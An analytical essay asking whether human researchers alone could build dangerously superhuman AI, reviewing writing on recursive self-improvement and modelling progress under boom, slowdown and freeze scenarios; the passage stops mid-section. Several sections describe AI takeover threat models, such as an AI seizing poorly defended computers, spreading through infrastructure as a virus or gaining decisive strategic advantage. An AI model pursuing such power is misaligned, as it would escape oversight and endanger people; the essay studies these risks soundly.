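# Takeoff without recursive self-improvement: could human researchers alone build a dangerously superhuman AI?

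## What counts as recursive self-improvement, and what would takeoff without it mean?

*Takeoff* is the transition from AI that roughly matches human abilities to AI far above them. Many accounts of how this could end in catastrophe involve recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems help to make more capable AI systems, which then contribute more to the next ones. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in 1965. A less common view is that this loop isn't necessary. Human researchers, continuing much as they have, might by themselves build a system able to gain dangerous power, for instance by developing new technology or manipulating people. Whether such a system would have harmful aims is a separate question, and the argument rests on the assumption that it could.

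We can't judge whether this view is right without settling what RSI is, and people who use the term disagree widely about that. To understand some of the disagreement, readers need a rough idea of how AI models are made.

### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. It is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers usually train one. They first have the network predict human-made text and other data, and an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. Then they tune it, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a score for each attempt guides the next adjustment. Over the past year, this second stage has started to use as much computing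 power as the first, or more. After training, the parameters stay fixed.

AI progress depends mainly on training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training), data, algorithms, and the researchers who look for better algorithms. Researchers find these mostly through experiments, which also need chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 research compute on final training runs and the rest on experiments.

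*Algorithmic efficiency* is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, so it rises when a better algorithm reaches the same result with less calculation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that matching GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at predicting text took 700 times less compute in 2026 than in 2019. Efficiency by this measure therefore grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Other estimates they collect range from 1.5 to 10 times a year, depending on the size of the models and how much of the training process the estimate covers.

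*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a company doubles its training compute and finds a method that needs a third as much calculation, its effective compute goes up sixfold, as if it had used six times as much compute with the old method. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, from better hardware (1.5 times), more spending on hardware (2.5 times) and better algorithms (3 times). Multiplying these factors is a simplification, since there is evidence that algorithmic gains are larger for big models than for small ones.

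Capability itself is harder to measure. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. A statistical fit assigns each model a capability value and each benchmark a difficulty value, on the same scale, to match the known results as closely as possible. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the expected score rises with capability along an S-shaped curve. The original fit used 1,324 results from 179 models.

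The scale is arbitrary, and only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index came out, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling in the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that a model could complete with a 50% success rate.

Cunningham and colleagues use a slope from Epoch's work of about 6.5 ECI points per unit of the natural logarithm of effective compute. At that slope, the sixfold gain above would add about 12 points, a bit more than half the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, and would make the tasks AI can manage about five times as long. A tenfold gain would add 15 points. Epoch AI's scores fit this fairly well from June 2024 to June 2026, when the frontier rose from 130 to about 162, or 16 points a year. They fit badly for the previous fifteen months, when the frontier gained only 4 points.

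Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot capture everything. Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding test and worse on one that used images. A system could likewise be well ahead in persuasion or laboratory science without its ECI reflecting it.

### From any feedback to full automation

In a 2026 note, two researchers at the evaluation organisation METR sort definitions of RSI by how strongly models' capabilities must feed back into improving models. Everyone agrees that RSI involves some such feedback. The note lists Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk among those who count any amount of it as RSI. Nathan Lambert reserves the term for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark require full autonomy.

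In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Favaro and Clark define RSI as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Clark has not always used the term this way. Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) quotes a newsletter in which Clark distinguishes this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of the AI companies. The philosopher Toby Ord deliberately uses the term broadly, to cover everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, whether progress explodes or the gains soon fizzle out.

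Cunningham and colleagues dropped RSI as a technical term and instead defined *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI's own contribution speeds up AI progress even when human labour and chips stop growing. In their basic model, this depends on two forces. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models find new algorithms faster, but the remaining ideas may get harder to find. Progress accelerates on its own if the net effect of a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency is to raise the flow of new improvements by more than 1%. If the flow rises by less, growth tails off once human labour and chips stop growing. They roughly estimate that self-sustaining acceleration requires one more ECI point to make AI research at least 15% more productive, and that the present figure is 9%.

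In the same model, either definition can be met without the other. Fully automated research could still slow down if good ideas ran out faster than the AI researchers improved, and progress could accelerate on its own while every research team still employed people.

### Rewriting oneself and building a successor

Older writing often pictured an AI improving itself directly, rather than a research programme. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "seed AI", in a passage Cunningham quotes, was built to understand and modify itself. A forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, calls this "hard" RSI, in which the system changes its own architecture and keeps its memories and goals. In "easy" RSI, AI researchers take over from human ones and train a new model from scratch, as if GPT-5 were to train GPT-6. The post suggests that the hard kind may be impossible with neural networks. One reply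 objected that the two kinds lie on a continuum, since an AI that writes most of the code for its own next version is already speeding up its own development.

Recent work on RSI is mostly about AI systems that help build their successors. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the improvement loop can run through AI agents, people, automatic tests and computers without any program changing its own code. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models that arrangement as a single system that can include human researchers. The loop can still be tight if people check and absorb the AI's contributions efficiently. The absence of a self-rewriting machine is therefore very weak evidence that RSI isn't happening.

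### What "without RSI" rules out

Suppose people at a company devise every experiment and interpret the results, while AI writes most of the code. (As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic.) If the company builds a system far beyond any human expert, has it done so without recursive self-improvement?

If people directed AI-assisted research that led to a dangerous system, Ord's definition would count this as recursive self-improvement (RSI) because AI contributed to the work. Favaro and Clark's would not, because no AI designed its successor on its own, and Lambert's would depend on the growth curve. Under Favaro and Clark's strict definition, "takeoff does not need RSI" is therefore a fairly weak claim. It says only that people might still be setting the research agenda when a dangerous system arrives, and Anthropic already thinks the likely next step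 is largely automated development under human direction. Under Ord's inclusive definition, the claim is much stronger. Nobody can test it by watching the frontier companies, because AI already helps them develop AI, and Ord traces small examples of this back to 2016. We can only ask whether research would have produced the same system without AI's contribution.

From here on, RSI keeps its broad meaning of AI contributing to more capable AI, which then contributes more. The contrast is with *human-led research*, in which people have the ideas, choose the experiments and judge the results, and AI is at most a tool. An agent that carries out an experiment someone has specified counts as a tool, even if it is very powerful, but an agent that decides what to test does not. In April 2026, Anthropic reported giving Claude agents an open problem in AI safety. People chose the problem and wrote the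 scoring rubric, but the agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, so this was no longer human-led research.

The boundary is still blurry, because a good enough tool also creates feedback. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never learns to judge which research is worth doing, its help with everything else would still make progress compound. The clean test is therefore whether people could build a dangerous system with no help from AI at all. If they could, AI tools would only bring the date forward. Ajeya Cotra's notion of "parity", also in Cunningham's collection, is a sensible outer limit for human-led research. A field reaches parity when removing the AIs would slow it more than removing all the humans. Past that point, calling the work human-led would be hard to justify, even if humans still approved the results.

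### Why training and self-play do not count

All machine learning is self-improvement in a weak sense, since the model gets better as it trains. But people, not the model, write the procedure that adjusts its parameters, and that procedure runs the same way whether the model is good or bad at AI research.

Self-play is harder to classify. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, reached a superhuman level at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Genewein and colleagues count this as RSI, of a data-driven kind they call "memetic". This is reasonable, because each improved version supplied stronger games for the next to learn from. They also note that AlphaZero's design stayed fixed and that such loops often level off.

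Self-play arguably doesn't count as recursive self-improvement (RSI). AlphaZero, for example, got better at board games but no better at designing programs that play them. People chose its network design, search method and measure of success, and it could change none of them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) draws a similar line in a survey of 1,250 papers. It distinguishes *bounded self-refinement*, which improves a system against a fixed outside standard, from open-ended RSI, which also changes the standard or the method of improvement. Nearly all of the papers fall into the bounded category, with automatic scoring and people auditing the outcome.

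Not counting reinforcement learning on artificial tasks as RSI makes the claim about human-led research easier to defend. It now makes up a large part of frontier training, so if it counted, hardly any route to a powerful AI would be free of RSI, and the definition alone would settle the dispute. However, when a model invents the training methods for its successor, that does count as RSI, because humans are no longer doing that research.

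### A level or a speed

"Takeoff" also has two meanings. Paul Christiano distinguishes slow from fast takeoff by speed. In his definition, quoted by Cunningham, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. Takeoff as defined at the start means that AI reaches a level far above human abilities, whether that takes a month or thirty years.

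*Superhuman AI* outperforms the best humans in a stated domain. AlphaZero, for example, is superhuman at chess but not at anything dangerous. *Superintelligence* outperforms humans, including large groups of experts, in virtually every domain. Genewein and colleagues set the bar at a system that would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to work on a single problem with 2010 technology, and that would need perhaps a tenth of the time. A system might become dangerous somewhere in the wide range between AlphaZero and that level.

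RSI mainly affects the speed of AI progress. Most of Ord's reasons to fear it are about speed: capabilities could outrun safety research, each new model could be a bigger jump than society has time to learn from, and a lead of a few months could become a huge gap in ability. Ord's remaining reason is that a single misaligned AI could corrupt all of its successors. Without RSI, these worries shrink but do not vanish, since effective compute growing tenfold a year is already fast. Much of that growth has come from more chips and more researchers rather than from AI improving itself, so progress can be fast without being self-sustaining.

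Slow progress can still produce dangerous AI. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that a system can be inadequately controlled without any acceleration, if its capabilities already exceed what its safeguards can handle. Takeoff without RSI doesn't depend on acceleration either. It requires human-led research to reach the dangerous level eventually, but leaves open how long that would take and how much warning people would have.

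## Who has argued that self-improvement is not needed, and on what grounds?

Writers on AI risk have defended versions of this claim since at least 2008, mostly in blog posts. Their argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human-led research can produce an AI that is superhuman in some strategically important domain, such as weapons design, hacking or persuasion.
2. Superiority in such a domain can give catastrophic power to the AI or to the people who control it.
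3. The AI or those people would use that power harmfully.
4. So preventing or detecting RSI is not enough to prevent a catastrophe.

Premise 3 is an assumption here. It includes the users because a superhuman tool with no aims of its own could still do enormous damage. Nielsen (2025) considers this the more fundamental danger, since superintelligence would confer great power and make dangerous technologies easier to create, whether or not a "rogue" system got out of control.

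Premise 1 requires much less than superintelligence, because superhuman ability in one domain is enough. The argument therefore depends more on premise 2, since not every superhuman skill is dangerous. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives technology design and strategic scheming as examples of abilities that might let an AI destroy humanity quickly, and it mentions an intelligence explosion as another way to gain such abilities.

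The objections in later sections apply to different steps. Premise 1 is false if human-led research runs out of data, money or ideas at around human level. It could also be true but irrelevant, if AI takes over AI research long before people get that far. Premise 2 is in doubt if slow experiments, scarce factories or wary humans would hold back even a brilliant AI, or if defenders would have AI of similar strength. Doubts about whether an AI would want to harm us concern premise 3. Someone could accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion, if the measures that catch self-improvement would also catch other dangerous progress.

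### Good's first machine

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that such a machine could design even better ones, and that this would cause an "intelligence explosion".

But in Good's account, people build the first ultraintelligent machine, and ultraintelligent machines design all the later ones. He thought the first would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". Because it surpasses every human at everything, it easily satisfies premise 1, and it does so before the explosion begins. Good's paper is therefore an odd source for the idea that superhuman AI requires RSI. It is also weak evidence for the opposite view, because it offers builders only a speculative theory of how the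 brain works.

### Seed AI and the debate with Hanson

Eliezer Yudkowsky's "seed AI" left people less to do, because once they had built it, it would do the rest of the development itself. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its original mission, according to the history *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, was to build safe advanced AI.

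In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on a blog about whether an AI could improve its abilities very quickly, or "go foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. In a post on 2 December, Yudkowsky called RSI the biggest reason to expect a sudden jump but "nowhere near being the only such factor", and discussed several others.

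Yudkowsky gave several reasons why an AI might become far more capable without improving itself. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, by his figure, and have similar brain anatomy, yet humans are vastly more capable. Perhaps a few final design changes could likewise turn a mediocre AI into an extraordinary one. An AI might also think much faster than a brain once people found the right algorithm, because neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, while the processors of 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second. Yudkowsky also suspected that scientists make poor use of the experimental data they already have, so a better thinker could find discoveries they had missed.

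The remaining routes in the post do involve RSI. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that runs on a thousand processors and needs fifty years to make its planned improvements to itself. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or legally rents a bigger cluster. Ten thousand times more computing power might make it improve itself only ten times faster, but that could be enough to start an explosion. The extra computing power matters this much only because the AI was already improving itself. Yudkowsky also expected a jump when an AI became able to do AI theory, which is also a case of RSI.

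Two days later Yudkowsky described the whole case as a "disjunction", meaning that there were many reasons to expect a cliff in the growth curve and not all of them had to be true. The claim is therefore older than the success of deep learning (the training of large neural networks), but the support for it was thin. Yudkowsky said that the comparison with chimpanzees only "lightly suggests" a threshold and might not apply to AI that programmers build. The argument from speed seems more solid, because the speed gap between chips and neurons is a fact about hardware, but fast thinking helps only where slow thinking limits progress. Yudkowsky still expected the real explosion to come from an AI that could do AI theory.

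Hanson's main objection applies with or without RSI. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help build better tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Few people understood so well where computing was heading, but the team never pulled far ahead of everyone else. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools take thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. In *How Different AGI Software*, he later said much the same about AI's progress at the board game Go, arguing that big innovations are rare and most of the value comes from many small ones.

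This objection leaves premise 1 mostly intact, because a large community of human researchers could still build a superhuman AI by accumulating thousands of small insights. The objection weakens premise 2 more, because if those insights spread as they accumulate, no single system will have much of a lead over the rest of the world.

### Danger before self-improvement

Over the next decade, several writers argued that AI could be catastrophic without an intelligence explosion. In *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, Krakovna (2015) replied to sceptics who dismissed AI risk because such an explosion sounded like science fiction. She argued that general AI would be an existential risk even if an explosion were impossible. Her grounds were that companies, governments and researchers all want AI to be as powerful as possible as soon as possible, and that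 nothing suggests human intelligence is the upper limit. She thought a machine with more speed, memory and computing power than a brain could well surpass us in important ways.

Those incentives explain why people would keep trying, but don't show that they would succeed. Much of the rest of Krakovna's case concerns premise 3, including the claims that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to acquire resources and that human values are hard to specify. Krakovna also argued that slow progress shouldn't reassure us, because governments and universities react so slowly that they might fail to keep up with an AI that took years to pass human level.

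Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* lists four ways AI could gain a decisive advantage over humanity, two of which don't depend on machines designing faster or smarter machines. In a "hardware overhang", computers are already plentiful when somebody discovers an algorithm for general intelligence, so thousands or millions of copies can run almost immediately. Alternatively, power could shift gradually as businesses and governments automate one task after another to save money, until AI systems run large parts of society. This gradual route barely needs premise 1, because employers could still choose an AI that is slightly worse than a human worker but much cheaper.

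Sotala explicitly drew the conclusion in step 4, that blocking one path to catastrophe is not enough if others remain open. That is correct, but a list of paths can make a risk look better supported than it is, because several of these paths would fail together if, say, AI stopped improving at a modest level. In a related post, *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016), Sotala suggested that a fairly small edge in one crucial skill, such as biological warfare, might be enough for an AI to take over.

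In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger sorted possible disasters by how powerful the AI is, and placed a large group of them before self-improvement starts. One example is a computer virus that contains narrow AI. It might be superhuman at finding security holes or writing phishing emails, and spread to vehicles, power stations and weapons, without being able to improve itself.

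They were fairly cautious about how much damage this would do. They thought a virus that affected only one kind of system wouldn't cause extinction. A global catastrophe would probably require many such viruses at once, or a single one that could infect nearly every computer, and somebody would have to design them for maximum harm. If the viruses improved gradually, antivirus companies might have time to prepare.

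Turchin and Denkenberger also discussed AI that gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, enough for complete world domination, without improving itself. It might develop new weapons, or help a nuclear power's secret service make better use of its existing forces, information and money. But they expected this advantage to be far less overwhelming than a superintelligence's, and thought whoever held it might still have to fight a war. They thought catastrophe was possible without RSI, but expected the danger from AI to peak after the first self-improving system appeared.

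A separate question is whether AI would become dangerous before it took over AI research. The forum writer AlexMennen (2017) argued in *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion* that this depends on whether AI turns out to be better, relative to humans, at programming AI or at taking over the world. AI was bad at programming AI in 2017, so it was reasonable to guess that this might be one of the last skills it acquired. That guess looks much weaker now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, though writing code is only part of doing research.

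AlexMennen also gave a reason not to overemphasize step 4. Without an intelligence explosion, an AI would outdo humans by a smaller margin, so its attempts to gain power would fail more often and containment would be more useful. People would probably also see the danger coming. AlexMennen therefore thought work done long in advance should perhaps focus on the explosion. This seems sensible for an AI that gains power slowly and openly, but less so for one that becomes superhuman at designing viruses without people noticing.

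An AI might also be able to improve itself but choose not to. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that AIs have much the same reason to fear more capable systems as people do. An AI that can't make its successor share its goals would take a serious risk by building one. Salib allows that some AIs might not recognise this risk, and that others might solve the problem and improve themselves safely. If Salib is right, a dangerous AI could exist for a long time without starting an intelligence explosion. But a company could still order an AI to work on the next model, and human researchers could carry on whatever the AI preferred.

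A 2019 report from the Future of Humanity Institute reached a similar ordering with a different argument. It described general intelligence as a collection of AI services instead of a single agent, and suggested that agents able to modify themselves heavily would probably appear in a world that already had superintelligent-level capabilities. This supports the claim that self-improvement is not needed, but only if RSI means an agent rewriting itself. AI services could still do much of the research that leads to those capabilities, which would be RSI in the broad sense.

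### What deep learning changed

In a September 2021 conversation published by MIRI, Yudkowsky said it now seemed possible that people could scale a system to somewhat above human level without RSI or the other "old tricks" he had once thought necessary. He had been unpleasantly surprised by how simple a system could be and still start to generalise, and by how quickly such systems improved with more computing power. He also found it more plausible than before that AI would stay capable but not superintelligent for a while before any explosion.

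In another published exchange, the AI researcher Richard Ngo criticised Yudkowsky's early writing for focusing on RSI. Soares and Bensinger replied in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022) that around 2008, most people either ignored the subject or thought AI could never far exceed humans. Ray Kurzweil expected Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in computing power, to continue unchanged even after AI could contribute to AI research. Hanson thought human power lay in culture, so a superintelligence couldn't outstrip humanity. Soares and Bensinger considered RSI a good reply to all of these views because it gave a clear reason why a smart enough AI would leave humans far behind. They said this was always the important conclusion, rather than "expect seed AI".

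They also explained why Yudkowsky's guess about seed AI had seemed reasonable. In 2003 no approach to AI worked very well, so it looked as though people would have to understand intelligence before they could build it. Anyone who did understand it could write a small, clean program and let it improve itself. Instead, researchers found fairly brute-force methods that produced a lot of intelligence but gave them very little understanding of it. Humans, they wrote, might "fumble their way" to an AI that can do extraordinary things before it does much self-improvement. If the first such AI has a messy and complicated mind, it might work out how to build deadly nanotechnology before it works out how its own mind functions.

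I think this is the best reason in the whole literature for taking the claim seriously.

Deep learning made it easier to build capable systems without understanding them. It also made it harder for anyone, including the systems themselves, to redesign their internals. But an AI doesn't need to understand its own parameters to help train a successor, because human researchers already train models without understanding the parameters.

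A reader replied that this history was misleading, because the Singularity Institute had intended to build a seed AI and RSI was therefore more than a way to win arguments. The reader cited the institute's website from around 2006 and a 2011 debate in which Yudkowsky jokingly called it the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions". The reader seems to be right, and Soares and Bensinger themselves say that seed AI was probably Yudkowsky's top guess before deep learning.

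The dispute affects how much weight these writers' opinions deserve. They expected catastrophe from a seed AI, and they still expected it after their argument no longer involved one. A critic could fairly suspect that they settled on the conclusion before they had the argument. The 2008 list of other routes is a partial defence, since recursive self-improvement was clearly central to Yudkowsky's case at the time. It is safer to examine the two most cited precedents than to rely on who predicted what.

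### Evolution as a precedent

Natural selection produced human intelligence without a designer and without early humans redesigning their own brains. General intelligence can therefore come from a process with no understanding of what it is making. Human researchers have some understanding, and can plan ahead and borrow ideas from one another, so it would be surprising if they could never produce general intelligence too.

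The last stage may even have been fairly easy. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky noted that a human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and that most of the architecture looks the same. If AI is similar, going from a mediocre general system to a very capable one might take only modest changes and moderately more computing power.

But evolution is weak evidence about how hard the task is. We would observe its success however unlikely it was, because observers exist only on planets where it succeeded. It also took a very long time, with about five million years for the final stage alone. And it stopped at human level, so it can't show that either evolution or human engineers could go further, which is what premise 1 requires.

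The comparison with chimpanzees is also weaker if the human advantage was, as Hanson thought, a one-time gain from being able to accumulate culture. There may then be no similar jump beyond human level, and a model trained on human writing would already have much of the benefit.

Evolution also bears on premise 2. Humans came to dominate other animals largely through knowledge and tools, while their brains changed little. A mind can evidently gain enormous power without redesigning itself. But writing, science and machines each helped people develop the next improvement, so this was also a feedback loop, and it took tens of thousands of years. An AI could start with everything humans have written down, but it might still need time to build on it.

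### AlphaZero as a precedent

DeepMind's game-playing systems are a closer match, because people designed them. According to a University of Alberta timeline, the original AlphaGo beat the professional Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero followed in October 2017, and AlphaZero, which also played chess and shogi, followed that December.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, concluded from AlphaGo Zero that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM". The system learned Go without any human games. Its neural network suggested moves, and a search procedure looked ahead from them, which usually produced better moves than the network did alone. Training then adjusted the network towards the moves the search selected, which improved the next search. After three days, the system was superhuman at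 Go.

Yudkowsky also counted AlphaGo Zero's result against Hanson. The program did better without the knowledge of Go that players had built up over centuries. DeepMind also did not need specialised parts from a large market of other companies, because the design was simpler than that of earlier versions.

AlphaGo Zero shows that the best human performance isn't a natural limit, and that a fixed procedure written by people can quickly take a system past it. But Go is unusually well suited to this. The rules are exact, a computer can simulate a game perfectly with little computation, the winner is always clear, and self-play always provides an opponent of the right strength. A biologist, by contrast, may wait weeks for the result of one experiment, and nobody can perfectly simulate voters or generals. AlphaZero's generality was also limited, because DeepMind trained a separate network for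 each game.

Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo is not a general AI. But humans also had the complete rules of Go, and still needed centuries to learn what the program learned in three days. Yudkowsky therefore thought it risky to assume that the rest of the world would be too hard for an AI to learn quickly. This is a fair warning, but the program learned by playing far more games than any person could, and in most of the real world that much practice isn't available.

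Language models partly close the gap. Commenting on a repost of Yudkowsky's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo observed that much of the essay also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a simple, standard design with a lot of computing power beat many specialised programs. These models were far more general than AlphaZero, and people designed them. However, they learned from human text, whereas AlphaGo Zero had surpassed human play by learning from games against itself.

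Reinforcement learning on top of a language model combines the two approaches. It should work best where a computer can score each attempt easily and reliably, as in mathematics and programming, and less well in biology or politics. Hacking is a worrying case for premise 1, because it is strategically important and a computer can often check whether an attack has worked.

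## How far could research go if AI gave it no help?

Evolution and AlphaZero show that powerful systems can arise without AI doing any of the research, but neither gives a rate of progress that we could apply to today's companies. To estimate that rate, we need a model of how people and chips produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues start from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones and add feedback from AI to AI research. Removing that feedback gives a rough idea of how far people could get alone.

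### The Jones model

The model has one equation:

Ȧ = L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ ("A dot") is its increase per year, and L is research labour. Economists usually put a constant in front for each researcher's productivity, but with the right choice of units it equals 1.

Each exponent is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another goes up by 1%. If λ is 0.5, 1% more researchers produce about 0.5% more improvements a year. λ is usually at most 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), calls this the "stepping-on-toes" effect.

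The other elasticity, 1−β, describes how existing algorithms affect the search for new ones. They can help, for instance by reducing the compute that experiments need. But people tend to find the easiest ideas first, which Ord calls "fishing out", and a larger β means a stronger fishing-out effect. If β is 1, the two effects cancel out, so a team of fixed size adds the same absolute amount of efficiency every year.

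Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

Ȧ/A = L^λ / A^β

As A rises, this growth rate falls unless L rises enough to make up for it. In the long run, efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as labour. Cunningham and colleagues call λ/β the *return to research*. If it is 1, each doubling of research labour eventually doubles efficiency.

AI research also needs chips, so they replace L with *research effort*, which combines human researchers, chips for experiments and AI researchers. Its growth rate is the average of these inputs' growth rates, weighted by how much companies spend on each. Suppose a company spends half its research budget on people and half on chips for experiments. If its staff grows by 10% a year and its chips double every year, its research effort grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year.

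We remove AI's help from the version with feedback by setting the elasticity of new improvements with respect to AI capability to zero and excluding AI researchers from research effort. This case is stricter than human-led research, where researchers can still use AI as a tool.

Without help from AI, the original Jones equation applies, in which earlier ideas still affect later ones, as they do in any field. Economists have found 1−β to be well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady progress has required more and more research. Studies of software and AI algorithms suggest the same. Progress therefore depends on how fast companies add people and chips.

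### If people and chips keep growing, slow down or stop

We can turn this into a forecast using the 6.5-point slope that links effective compute to the ECI. The yearly ECI gain is 6.5 × ln(growth in training compute × growth in efficiency).

We also need an estimate of the return on research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency tripled each year. They estimate that research effort also roughly tripled, since staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. That makes the return about 1, but this is rough because nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their research budgets.

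In the **boom** scenario, recent growth continues. Training compute, which has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, grows 4.5-fold a year, and efficiency keeps tripling every year. Effective compute then grows 13.5-fold a year, and the ECI rises by 6.5 × ln 13.5, or about 17 points a year.

**Slowdown.** Suppose instead that each year training compute only doubles and research effort grows by a factor of 1.5. With a return of 1, efficiency eventually grows at the same rate as research effort. Effective compute then triples each year, which adds about 7 points.

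Progress wouldn't fall to that rate immediately, because companies would still have their existing researchers and chips. If λ and β are both 1, the gain is about 10 points in the first year, between 8 and 9 in the second, and just above 7 by the fifth.

**Freeze.** Finally, suppose nobody adds researchers or chips, and training runs stay the same size. With λ = β = 1, efficiency rises each year by about 1.1 times its starting level. After five years it is about 6.5 times as high as at the start, compared with 243 times if it had kept tripling every year. The ECI gains about 12 points over those five years, 5 of them in the first year and about 1 in the fifth.

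| | Training compute per year | Research effort per year | Efficiency after 5 years | ECI gain over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | × 4.5 | × 3 | × 243 | 85 |
| Slowdown | × 2 | × 1.5 | × 19 | 42 |
| Freeze | × 1 | × 1 | × 6.5 | 12 |

It's hard to know what these points would mean in practice. If every 5 points still doubled the length of tasks AI can do, a system that can do a week's work today could do about five weeks' work after five years of the freeze, and about six years' work after five years of the slowdown. For the boom, the same calculation gives more than 2,000 years of work, which suggests we shouldn't extend the rule that far.

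The slowdown result doesn't depend much on the return to research. Other estimates of efficiency growth, from 1.5 to 10 times a year, would put the return between about 0.4 and 2.1, and the long-run gain between 5.5 and 10 points a year. The gain can't fall much lower because doubling the training compute contributes 4.5 points by itself.

The freeze is more sensitive to the assumptions. If λ and β are both 0.5, the return is still 1, but efficiency grows 14-fold in five years and the ECI gains 17 points. However, algorithmic gains seem to be larger in large training runs, which could make the freeze worse. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, a better algorithm is useful only with enough training compute to exploit it, so progress with a fixed number of chips would eventually stop.

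They also offer the more hopeful explanation that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because their supply of chips kept growing. If researchers knew they would get no more chips, they could look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent.

### How well does the model fit?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, scores 141.8 on Epoch AI's index, and Claude Opus 4.8, released on 28 May 2026, scores 157.7. That is a gain of 16 points in 15 months, or just under 13 a year. At the boom rate, the gain would have been 21 points.

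However, these two models understate frontier progress. The best score rose 19 points over the same period, or 15 points a year. Each recent model's score is uncertain by about 3 points, so the boom rate is only slightly too high for this period.

The fit is much worse without reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that non-reasoning models raised the frontier by only 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025. The frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

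If the relationship between effective compute and capability returned to what it was before, capability would rise by only 2 or 3 points a year under the slowdown. Even the recent trend is hard to measure precisely. Epoch AI reports that several other curves fit the data about as well, and that one of the four measures it examined showed no acceleration.

The recent rates also include some help from AI, so we can't treat them as the pace of unaided research. Cunningham and colleagues cite surveys in which technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic staff in spring 2026 estimated about four times. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. But in early 2025, estimates of AI's effect on engineering weren't clearly above zero, and one influential study found that AI slowed programmers down.

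With a return to research of 1, doubling research effort eventually adds 4.5 ECI points, and quadrupling it adds 9. So if AI help had quadrupled research effort between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, and this had already taken full effect, people alone would still have achieved about 7 of the 16 points. The true share is probably larger, because extra research effort takes time to improve algorithms, and making engineers four times as productive doesn't make experiments run four times as fast.

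The timing also suggests that people can speed up progress without much help from AI. The faster trend began with reasoning models in September 2024, before AI coding agents were very useful. Data from mid-2026 would be harder to use as evidence about unaided research. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

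### A century of research in a decade

Another approach is to ask forecasters. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) considered a company that has built a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding part of AI research as well as the best human engineers, but faster and more cheaply. They asked how long the company's researchers would need to go further without using it. As in the freeze, the company gets no more researchers or chips, and can't use more compute to train a system.

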